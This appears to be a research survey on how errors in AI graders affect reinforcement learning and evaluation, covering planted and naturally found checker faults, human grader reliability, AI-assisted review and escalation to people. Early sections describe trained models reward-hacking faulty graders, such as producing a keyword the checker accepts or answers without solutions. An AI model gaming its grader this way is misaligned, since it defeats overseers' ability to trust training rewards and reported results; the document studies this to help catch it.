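Gupta and Joshi summarise a controlled study of exploitable errors, in which researchers planted faults in an otherwise reliable checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any response containing a certain keyword, the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. With a different trigger, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a third trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

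Models also find faults in a grader that nobody planted. Five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed when the reward came from one AI grader that gave pass-or-fail verdicts. In most of those five, the model settled within about 170 training steps on responses that contained no solution. A team that trained the model only once would have had an even chance of missing the fault.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI graders, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a grader of 30 billion parameters, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a grader of 4 billion parameters, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the grader kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller one accepted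 were wrong. The researchers ran each training setup only once and could not tell which property of the grader caused the decline.

A model can also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker rejected answers in English, one model began to answer in Chinese. According to Gupta and Joshi, false negatives that cover a whole domain can still stall learning. Unlike exploitable false positives, they do not reward wrong responses.

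Some grading faults recur, but the model cannot exploit them. If the tests for a few problems are weak, wrong programs for those problems pass every time, but the model cannot choose which problems it gets. In one coding experiment, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Wrong programs were not rewarded more often over the 800 steps.

### Where the studies conflict

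Gupta and Joshi point out that Plesner and colleagues' paper and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), whose titles seem to contradict each other, studied different errors. In *Noisy Data*, the false references were wrong answers that the model itself had given, so the model earned a reward whenever it repeated a mistake it already tended to make. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the errors partly cancelled out. They state that they did not test lasting blind spots.

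| Error in the reward | Task | Loss compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed for 20% of groups, redrawn each time | Python | Under 1 point |
| Reversed for 10% of single responses | Python | 3.6 points |
| Reversed for 40% of questions | MATH-500 | 3.8 points |
| References replaced by the model's own mistakes, 10% of them | Five mathematics benchmarks | 1.5 points |
| The same, all of them | Five mathematics benchmarks | 9.8 points |
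| Any response with a certain keyword accepted | Arithmetic | 85.0 points |

The rows come from different models and tests, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is very different from the others. The checker in that experiment could have looked almost perfect if tested on responses that rarely contained the keyword.

The type of error does not fully explain how much errors harm training. Cai and colleagues added random errors with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 while training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.4%, compared with 31.8% for correct rewards and 20.3% before training. Almost all of the gain disappeared, although a J of 0.7 should only slow learning. At a J of 0.4, the model finished at 14.5%, below its score before training. By contrast, the single-response errors in the Python experiment had a J of 0.8 and removed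 less than a tenth of the gain from training.

Chance within small groups of responses seems to account for part of this. In a separate comparison by Cai and colleagues, raising the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 reduced the loss from 9.3 points to 6.5. The two studies also differ in task, model size and training settings, and neither isolates the effects of these differences. Gupta and Joshi cite a third study in which random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring a common limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points in that study, so some of the harm came from the training method.

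It is also unclear why random rewards help Qwen models. The models may have memorised test problems, the limit on updates may reinforce their existing behaviour, or strong models may simply benefit more. Researchers disagree on whether to choose a grader for its precision or its J. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues in favour of precision, but Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that their experiments cannot settle the question. In their main test of unequal error rates, swapping a and b did not change the pattern of learning signals.

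### Rechecking rejected responses

One remedy, described earlier for answer checking, is to recheck the responses that a rule-based checker rejects. Xu and colleagues measured how much learning signal is lost to wrongful rejections. During training with a rule-based checker, about 20% of all responses were correct but rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct response for 50% of the problems, while a check with language models found none for 35%. The model being trained had therefore solved the remaining 15% of problems at least once but learned nothing from those correct answers.

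Gupta and Joshi report that using TinyV, their small answer-checking model, to recheck answers the rules had rejected raised final scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points. The test covered only false negatives that the rules produced naturally.

Cai and colleagues also used TinyV but had less success. The table gives average scores on the six mathematics benchmarks. The last column adds a correction for the estimated false negative rate.

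| Model | Before training | Rules | Language model only | Rules with rechecking | Rechecking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Rechecking alone did worse than the plain rules for three of the four models. One possible reason is that the researchers rechecked only a random 10% of rejections, so the same correct answer could earn a reward one time and not the next. TinyV may also have been less accurate without the reference answer. With a different checking model, CompassVerifier-3B, rechecking raised the first model's average from 31.6 to 33.0. Whether rechecking helps seems to depend on how good the checking model is.

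### Correcting for estimated error rates

Another approach leaves the verdicts alone and changes how much each one counts. Cai and colleagues tested two such corrections.

The backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with (r − a)/J. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted response gets 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The grader accepts a correct response 80% of the time, so a correct response averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong response averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These are the rewards a perfect grader would give. The drawback is that dividing by J magnifies chance variation when J is small.

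The forward correction needs only b. An accepted response gets b and a rejected one gets b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training lowers the probability of wrong responses and has no direct effect on the probability of correct ones. Correct responses still become more likely, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1.

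The researchers skipped the usual step of subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, because it would cancel both corrections. With random errors at a J of 0.4, uncorrected training reached 14.5%, the backward correction reached 26.4%, and the forward correction reached 30.5%, close to the 31.8% reached with correct rewards.

It is less clear why the forward correction works. Its values, 0.2 and −0.8, are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 minus 0.8. In the idealised theory, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, subtracting a constant does not change the average update, so the correction cannot be removing a bias. It does change the update from a small batch. When all eight responses fail, the model learns nothing under the usual method, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

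Two of their results support this reading. Final scores hardly changed when the researchers supplied wrong values of b between 0.1 and 0.3. With a simpler training algorithm, where the corrected and uncorrected rewards differed only by the constant, the correction raised the MATH-500 score from 54.6% to 69.2%. The correction does help, but its benefit may depend less on knowing the grader's error rate than the theory suggests.

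Both corrections also worked when the false negative rate varied with answer format, which breaks the independence assumption. But Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when wrong references matched the model's own mistakes. They also note that nobody has tested either method against an exploitable false positive. Knowing an average error rate would help little there, because the rate rises as the model learns the trigger.

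### Auditing fresh responses during training

Error rates change as the model changes, so Cai and colleagues re-estimated b at every update. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 responses, the rules accept 300 and reject 700. TinyV rechecks a random 70 of the rejected responses and finds 7 correct. Since it checked a tenth of the rejections, the estimated number of false negatives is 70. If all 300 accepted responses are correct, b is 70/370, or 19%. The researchers smoothed the estimates over time to limit the effect of any one unusual batch.

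In one run the estimate reached about 78%, far above the 7% to 14% that Huang's team found on average for rule-based checkers in mathematics. Adjusting for TinyV's own measured errors hardly changed the estimate. An estimate this far from other measurements needs a separate check before anyone relies on it.

This kind of audit also misses false positives, the most dangerous errors, because it assumes that every accepted response is correct. Suppose the model learns to write wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the grader accepts 990 of 1,000 responses. Few or none of the 10 rejected responses would be correct, so the measured false negative rate would be near zero, and the grader would appear to have improved even though the training had failed.

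Auditing accepted responses as well would reveal this. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues used CompassVerifier-3B to recheck samples of both accepted and rejected responses and estimate error rates. The average benchmark score was 34.5% with the backward correction and 34.9% with the forward correction, compared with 33.0% for rechecking alone. They did not test whether the audit would catch a model exploiting the grader.

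The auditor should also make different mistakes from the grader. A second language model may accept the same faulty responses, but a person or a rule-based check against the answer key probably would not. For proofs, which no simple rule can check, the DeepSeekMath-V2 team labelled new proofs as its proof-writing model improved.

Even a perfect auditor may have to intervene often. In the experiments with planted faults, researchers replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every ten steps meant that training was delayed rather than stalled, but preventing a collapse required doing it every two steps, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

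Repairing the grader works better but does not last. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers retraining an AI grader on the faults they had found in it. The retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives in two sets of training runs, but a new search then found other triggers, which the repaired graders accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tested any defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

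Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers measure both error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and report them with a trusted score alongside the training reward. These two measurements would show that the grader had failed, but not when. Some collapses took hold within about 170 steps, so a team that wants to go back to a sound earlier version of the model would need to run audits far more often than every 170 steps.

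## How reliable human graders are, with and without AI help

Most accuracy figures for AI graders of proofs and partial answers are measured against marks given by people, which researchers often call "human ground truth". People overlook errors and apply different standards. The way researchers deal with these problems changes the marks and can make the AI grader look more accurate than it is.

### How researchers make human labels

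Graders usually start by practising on a shared set of responses and agreeing on rules for doubtful cases, a step called calibration. Two or more graders then mark each response independently. The researchers combine the marks by majority vote or averaging, ask the graders to discuss disagreements, and sometimes drop responses that remain in dispute. These steps can improve the labels, but they can also make the AI grader look better than it is.

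Suppose three people and an AI grader each judge 90% of proofs correctly and make unrelated mistakes. Any two of them agree on 82% of the proofs. The majority verdict of the three people is right 97% of the time, so the AI agrees with it on about 88% of the proofs. If researchers compare this 88% with the 82% agreement between individual people, the AI looks better than a person, although all four are equally accurate.

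Calibrated graders agree more with one another, but they are not necessarily more correct. An AI grader will also agree with them more if its prompt contains the same rules they use, as the prompts in ProofBench and the Google patch study did.

Discussion corrects real mistakes, but its effect depends on which responses the graders discuss. If they re-examine only the responses where a person and the AI disagree, agreement will almost always rise. Suppose the two disagree on 12 of 100 responses, and a second look shows that the person was wrong about 5. Correcting those 5 labels raises agreement from 88% to 93%. Mistakes that the person and the AI share stay in the labels because nobody rechecks them.

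Disputed responses tend to be hard for AI graders too, so dropping them raises the AI's score. Krumdick and colleagues dropped responses that had no clear verdict, and the higher of the two kappas in the Google study excludes the disputed patches. Dropping a response is reasonable if the question has no right answer, but the accuracy figure then applies only to clear cases.

### The Open Proof Corpus

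*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collects human verdicts on proofs by language models. Over four weeks, 13 people graded 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems. All the graders had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They saw the official solution when there was one, marked each proof correct or incorrect, and explained why.

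Four experienced graders first tested the procedure on about 300 proofs, roughly a third of which were each graded by two people. The researchers used the results to clarify the instructions, including how large a gap a correct proof may contain. One of the graders acted as coordinator, reviewed disagreements throughout the project, and spoke to anyone whose verdicts often differed from the others'.

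Graders could decline a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted. If nobody else took it on, the proof was left out, which made the collection a little easier to grade. Graders could also mark a verdict as uncertain, but they did so for less than 3% of the proofs.

Two people graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If 43% of these proofs were correct, as in the whole collection, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80. Most disagreements arose because one grader overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. Graders disagreed much more often than they reported being uncertain, which suggests they often didn't realise a proof was doubtful.

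Dekoninck and colleagues estimate each grader's error rate, p, from the agreement rate. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives a p of about 5%. The formula assumes that the graders' mistakes are unrelated, but some flaws are hard for everyone to see. Suppose every grader misses the flaw in 4% of the proofs. The agreement rate could still be 90.4%, but each grader would be wrong about 9% of the time.

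The researchers also tested AI graders on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89.3%, or 90.8% when they took the majority of five judgments per proof. They conclude that it grades as well as a person. The comparison is fairly even because GPT-5's 89.3% and the human graders' 90.4% both measure agreement with people who make mistakes, not accuracy. But the two figures come from different sets of proofs and have margins of error of about three points, so GPT-5 could be somewhat better or worse than the human graders. Neither figure would reflect any flaws that GPT-5 and all the human graders miss.

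In this test, GPT-5 graded without the official solutions that the human graders had. Giving it the solutions hardly changed its agreement, from 89.3% to 89.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement fell by 2.7 points and o3's rose by 2.8, but none of the changes was statistically significant. This fits ProofBench's finding that a reference solution helps much less than a marking scheme. The test also required only a pass-or-fail verdict, so there was no partial credit to decide.

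The human verdicts also show that a right answer can come with an incorrect proof. On 112 problems with final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score dropped by 8% when the proof had to be correct too, and o3's dropped by almost 30%.

### Did AI summaries change the graders' verdicts?

After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began to show the graders summaries in which o4-mini described each proof and pointed out possible gaps and errors. They told the model not to give a verdict. The graders reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

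To check whether the summaries biased the graders, the researchers measured how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts on the proofs, before and after introducing the summaries. The agreement rate did not change significantly, so they concluded that the summaries had not biased the graders.

The test makes a large shift unlikely, because agreement should have jumped if graders had begun to follow o4-mini on many proofs. It cannot rule out a small shift. If 400 proofs came before the change and 4,000 after it, and o4-mini agreed with people on about 84% of them, the difference in agreement before and after would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. GPT-5 and the human graders were about one point apart, so even a bias well below four points could affect that comparison.

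The proofs also differed before and after the change. The researchers added harder problems when models did well, replaced one of the models partway through, and kept refining the instructions. If harder proofs lowered agreement while the summaries raised it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

Even a perfectly measured agreement rate would not show whether the summaries helped or misled graders. A summary may move a grader closer to o4-mini's verdict by pointing out a real error or by making a false claim that the grader believes. A stronger test would give graders the summaries for a random half of the proofs, then compare their verdicts on both halves with those of careful graders who saw no summaries. The researchers withheld the summaries in their best-of-n experiments, where o4-mini selected the proofs.

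### People and AI marking the same exams

Three studies from 2026 compare human and AI marks on university exams. They cover students' work, so their error rates may not apply to language models' responses, in which polished writing often hides a serious flaw. They do show how much human markers disagree on the same scripts, and how much the comparison with AI depends on how researchers use the human marks.

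Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, studied a computer vision exam with 570 students and a machine learning exam with 1,038. Two people had independently marked each script. On average, their totals differed by 2.61 marks out of 35 in computer vision and 5.13 out of about 65 in machine learning, or 7% to 8% of the available marks in each exam. Ten fixed pairs of graders split the computer vision scripts. The average difference within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks, so a student's result depended partly on who marked the script.

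The AI graders received a reference solution, a marking scheme and grading guidelines, but did not run the students' code. The researchers first compared the AI totals with the average of the two human totals. As they acknowledge, this favours the AI, because averaging cancels some of each person's error. If the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, an AI exactly as unreliable as one person would differ from the human average by √3/2 times as much as two people differ from each other. On this exam, that would be 2.26 marks, compared with 2.61 between the two people.

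They therefore also treated the AI as a third grader, using the formula

d = (|AI − G₁| + |AI − G₂|)/2 − |G₁ − G₂|

where G₁ and G₂ are the human totals. Suppose the two people give a script 24 and 28 marks and the AI gives it 27. The AI differs from them by 3 marks and 1 mark, or 2 on average, and they differ from each other by 4, so d is −2. A negative average over all the scripts means that the AI disagrees with the people less than they disagree with each other.

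| AI grader, computer vision exam | Average difference from the human average | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.64 | −0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | +0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | +1.13 |

The third-grader test shows no clear difference between GPT-5.5 and a person, even though GPT-5.5's 2.43 seems better than the human graders' 2.61 (lower is better). Both Gemini models do better than a person on this test. As Habibullah and colleagues point out, "better" here means more consistent with the graders, not necessarily more correct. If both human graders habitually make the same mistake, an AI that also makes it will score well.

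The AI's advantage can also depend on a few sentences in the prompt. When the researchers added three sentences that called for harsh marking, including "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly", 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 marks. Some gave nearly every student zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 1.86 to 2.75, but that put it above the 2.61 difference between human graders.

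Training on human marks largely removed this weakness. Five small models trained on about 3,900 examples from the two exams matched or beat a human grader in the third-grader test, and harsh prompts barely affected them. Their errors were larger on scripts that the two human graders had marked differently, probably because the marking scheme was unclear there.

The results were much worse on a discrete mathematics exam in Sapkota and Murshed (2026), *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*. They had six AI graders mark 28 scripts with a strict prompt, then with a more lenient one because the first results looked too harsh. The lenient prompt cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the total from 12.7 points to 8.0, the lowest of any AI grader. That is still a large error, since the human totals covered a range of about 30 points. Averaged over the seven questions, no AI grader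 matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of answers.

The strict prompt gave the highest correlation with the human totals, 0.58, compared with 0.34 for the same model under the lenient prompt. With only 28 scripts, the difference could be due to chance. Sapkota and Murshed chose the lenient prompt after seeing results on these scripts, so that prompt needs testing on new ones. They do not report how closely two human graders would have agreed, which makes it hard to tell how much of the error comes from the AI and how much from uncertain human marks.

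### A correlation of 0.97 and a generous grader

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark a computer graphics exam handwritten in a mix of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, was the only human grader and marked the papers before seeing the AI's marks. On 20 papers, the correlation between their totals was 0.97. General leniency does not lower a correlation, and the AI gave an average of 0.68 more marks out of 20.

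On a single paper, the AI's total was expected to fall between about 0.7 marks below the human total and 2 marks above it, enough to change some students' grades. The AI sometimes gave credit for the right keywords without an explanation, or misread an answer that a student had crossed out.

AlGhamdi calculated these figures after revising some of the marks. Once both sets of marks were complete, AlGhamdi reviewed the answers on which the graders differed by at least half a mark and changed 18 of the 440 marks. Eight changes raised a human mark to match the AI's, and seven overrode an AI mark. The changes may all have been justified, but most of them brought the two graders closer, so the original gap was probably larger than 0.68.

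On 15 other papers, where AlGhamdi changed no marks, the AI gave 1.18 marks more than the human. The two samples contain different papers, so the revisions may explain only part of the difference. When the AI marked the same 15 papers again a week later, it gave 1.37 marks more than the human. Its two totals for each paper differed by 0.78 marks on average, while its first totals differed from the human ones by 1.45. Running the AI twice without comparing it to the human would have shown that it was fairly consistent, but not that it gave higher marks.

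### What a critique does to a reviewer

A reviewer who reads an AI's critique before deciding may catch an error they would have missed, but may also accept a false claim and reject a correct response. In an invented example, 30 of 100 responses are flawed. Working alone, a reviewer catches 18 of them and wrongly rejects 4 of the 70 correct ones, making 16 mistakes. With critiques, the same reviewer catches 25 flawed responses but wrongly rejects 14 correct ones, so total mistakes rise to 19. A critique that reports no errors can also do harm if the reviewer then stops looking.

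In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an early study of assisted review, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. To make training data, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of these programs, using their own descriptions as references.

The researchers compared critiques from contractors working alone, from CriticGPT alone, and from contractors who started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and those who wrote critiques spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who had written them. These raters saw a description of a known bug, which made their ratings more consistent.

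Contractors who used CriticGPT covered the serious problems much more fully than contractors working alone, and about as fully as CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than unassisted contractors' critiques. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. These results suggest that they removed many of its false claims but accepted some, and that CriticGPT supplied most of the extra coverage.

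Some of that extra coverage may come from longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues found that people working alone made fewer comments, and they consider this the main reason people caught fewer bugs than the AI. The raters scored the critiques, not a final verdict on whether each program was correct, so the experiment does not show whether AI help led to better verdicts.

In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training responses, mostly not code, that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the response with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" responses a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

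The 6% alone shows that a single human rating can miss serious problems. But the gap between 6% and 24% does not measure how much a critique helps a reviewer, because CriticGPT had selected responses it considered faulty. An unassisted reviewer would probably have found more than 6% of those faulty too. In some of the 24%, the reviewer may also have believed a false claim from CriticGPT. Having people review the same responses without the critiques would have separated these explanations.

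### Measuring over-reliance on the AI's verdict

If graders see an AI's verdict before they give their own, their labels may no longer be an independent check on that AI. Suppose an AI grader is right about 90% of responses and a reviewer working alone is right about 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 78% of responses. If the reviewer instead sees the AI's verdicts first and adopts 30% of them without checking, agreement rises to about 85%. Measured against the reviewer's labels, the AI appears seven points more accurate, although it hasn't changed. The reviewer's own accuracy also rises slightly, to 86.5%, so a study that measured only reviewer accuracy would treat this copying as a benefit of AI help.

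The studies above give only indirect evidence of how often this happens. AlGhamdi recorded the human marks first, so we know that eight were later raised to match the AI's. But those changes came from a deliberate review of disagreements, so they do not show how seeing the AI's mark first would have affected the grading.

One way to measure anchoring is to show graders an earlier score that is unrelated to the answer and so should not affect their mark. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes such an experiment with AI graders, which mark an answer from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers add a random score from 0 to just under 4 to the prompt and present it as a genuine earlier score. They also add an attempt number in this condition, so the earlier score may not be the only cause of any change in the marks.

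A similar experiment with people could use proofs that experts have already checked carefully. Some graders, chosen at random, would see an AI verdict before giving their own, and the researchers would make some of those verdicts wrong on purpose. They would need to report results separately for right and wrong verdicts, because if the AI is usually right, the average over all proofs could improve even if graders accepted nearly every wrong verdict.

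## Dividing the work between the AI grader and human reviewers

Experts can rarely read more than a small share of the responses that an AI grader marks, so a team has to decide what to have them do. The experts can correct the reference or marking scheme, review grades that look doubtful, re-grade a random sample, or label responses that the team uses to adjust the grader.

| Use of expert time | What it fixes | What it leaves unfixed |
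|---|---|---|
| Correct the reference or scheme once | Every wrong grade that the fault causes | The grader's own mistakes in reading responses |
| Review selected grades | The wrong grades among those selected | Wrong grades that look safe |
| Re-grade a random sample | The average score | Nearly all the individual grades |
| Label responses to recalibrate or retrain the grader | Habits that show up in the labels, such as leniency | Rare errors, and new ones that appear later |

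Suppose an AI grader has marked 10,000 responses and made 1,000 mistakes, and the experts have time to read 400 of the responses. If they choose at random, they will correct about 40 mistakes. If they choose grades that look doubtful, and 40% of those are wrong, they will correct 160, so this method is better for reducing mistakes. But the experts can't estimate how many mistakes remain (840) from the grades they reviewed, because those aren't typical of the rest. From a random sample, they could have estimated that about one grade in ten was wrong.

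### Correcting the reference once

A fault in a reference affects the grading of every response to that problem. If ten models each attempt a problem 20 times, one wrong answer in the key can spoil 200 verdicts, and an expert can repair them all by correcting the answer and running the grader again. Correcting a marking scheme can also improve many verdicts at once. In the Google patch study, a few edits to each scheme brought the AI grader much closer to the human raters.

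There may be no good substitute for rechecking answer keys that could be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong references in training.

Reviewers often don't need to check everything, because a few bad items can cause much of the harm. In a coding study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers could predict before training which tests would reward wrong code by examining 16 sample programs per task. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those wrong rewards. Language models can draft the missing tests, but in another audit 61.9% of the tests a model wrote for this purpose wrongly rejected the reference solution. Running each new test on the reference solution catches that fault without taking up an expert's time.

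A perfect reference doesn't prevent a grader from misreading a response. A grader that overlooks a false lemma in a polished proof will do so even if an expert has checked the official solution.

### Sending doubtful grades to people

Escalation means sending a case to a person when the AI grader is uncertain or several graders disagree. The simplest signal is the probability the grader assigns to its own verdict, but this is usually too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two chat responses. It matched the human preference 72% of the time, and its confidence differed from its rate of agreement by an average of 22 percentage points.

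The researchers therefore measure confidence by prompting the grader five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the five sets of probabilities. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low. This method cut the average gap from 22 points to about 10.

They then use human labels to decide how much confidence is enough:

1. People label about 500 cases, and the grader judges the same cases.
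2. The researchers set a very strict confidence threshold and count how often the grader disagrees with people on the cases above it.
3. From this count they calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance.
4. They lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the rate they are willing to tolerate.

In an invented example, a team tolerates 10% disagreement between the grader and people and wants to be 90% sure of staying within it. At one threshold, 200 of the 500 cases qualify and the grader disagrees with people on 12 (6%). The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the team can try a lower threshold. At the next threshold, 300 cases qualify and the grader disagrees on 24 (8%). The upper limit is now about 10.4%, so the team returns to the stricter threshold.

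If a cheap model's confidence is below its threshold, the system passes the case to a stronger model with its own threshold. In the main experiments, the order was Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If no model meets its threshold, the system gives no verdict.

The procedure guarantees, with a chosen probability (90% in the experiments), that the grader will agree with people on at least the chosen share of the cases it answers. The guarantee can fail because an unlucky set of human labels can produce a threshold that is too low. The table shows the results of Jung and colleagues repeating the procedure 1,000 times with different random sets of labels. Both datasets contain human preferences rather than judgements of correctness.

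| | Summaries, target 90% agreement | Chat, target 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that got a verdict | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Repetitions that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| The same, taking GPT-4's confidence at face value | 42.0% | 0.1% |

The AI grader gave no verdict in about four cases in ten. At that rate, a set of 10,000 responses would leave around 4,000 for human reviewers, far more than most teams can read. Those teams would have to accept a lower target, use a better grader or leave some responses ungraded.

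The unanswered cases are also harder for people. When Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per case, an average of 90% of people chose the majority label on the answered cases and 82% on the unanswered ones. A second reviewer would often disagree with the first on these harder cases, so a team should plan for at least two reviewers per case.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that the labelled cases and the cases to be graded come from the same source. Jung and colleagues broke this assumption by setting thresholds on some chatbots' responses and applying them to others', and they still met the target more than 90% of the time. A change of model could matter more in mathematics, where Zhou and colleagues found that graders miss far more of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's. Thresholds set on last year's proofs may fall far short of the target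 on this year's, so a team should collect new labels whenever much stronger models arrive.

The guarantee also applies to average agreement across all answered cases, so a useless grader can meet it. If only 8% of the proofs were correct, a grader that confidently failed every proof would reach 92% agreement and meet a 90% target. Setting separate thresholds for passes and fails would prevent this, but it requires enough labelled examples of each.

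### Why confident mistakes escape review

Teams that can't get useful confidence figures from a grader often run several graders and escalate the cases where the graders disagree. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes PAJAMA, a system that uses less computation by checking for disagreement among short programs instead. A language model writes the programs, each of which scores responses by a different criterion, and PAJAMA sends a pair of responses to a language model only when the programs conflict or are nearly undecided. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, PAJAMA was 5 percentage points more accurate than the grader alone and 2.9 times as fast. The test used preference data, and the difficult cases went to a model, not to people.

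Disagreement between graders can reveal a mistake only if at least one of them avoids it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often that happens with nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

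The number of independent graders that would carry as much information as the panel is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine graders count as nine. If all the graders make exactly the same errors, φ is 1 and they count as one. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, no number of extra graders could bring the total above about 2.6.

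All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent graders would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. A team that sent every disagreement to human reviewers would have had to review the other 681 questions. The reviewers would have seen about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong majority verdicts, but not the other 29, on which all nine models agreed. Most teams could not review two-thirds of their cases, and reviewing only the closest votes would miss more errors.

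Choosing graders from different companies barely helped. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. Some of the shared mistakes may come from ambiguous sentences, where the majority answer is only one of several reasonable ones. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 effective votes.

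These are language questions, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in tasks such as code review. On preference data, a test gave 1.99 effective votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found 3.51 for ten open-weight graders. In mathematics, Grayzel's three graders also tended to pass the same wrong proofs.

A threshold based on human labels accounts for errors that the graders share, because people mark these errors as disagreements during calibration. Those disagreements count toward the 10% that the team tolerates. A simple vote among graders doesn't account for shared errors, so a unanimous verdict can look almost certain when it is not. Under either method, a confident mistake never reaches a reviewer. To find these mistakes, a team has to check a random sample of the confident grades or use another kind of check, such as running the program or verifying a step in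 Lean.

### Re-grading a random sample

A random sample includes confident and doubtful grades in their true proportions, so it shows how far the AI grader's average is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for using such a sample to correct an average. For grading, the formula is

corrected average = AI's average over all responses + average of (human grade − AI grade) on the sample

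Suppose an AI grader passes 62% of 10,000 responses. Experts grade a separate random sample of 400, which the AI has also graded. The AI wrongly passed 8% of the sample and wrongly failed 2%, so its pass rate on the sample was 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 62% gives a corrected pass rate of 56%.

The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty in the correction with the much smaller uncertainty in the AI's average:

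1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the AI grades / 10,000)

The variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the variance of the AI grades is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. These give a margin of 3.2 points. If the team used only the 400 human grades, the estimate would still be about 56%, but the margin would be 4.9 points. The experts would have to grade about 930 responses to get the margin down to 3.2 points without the AI.

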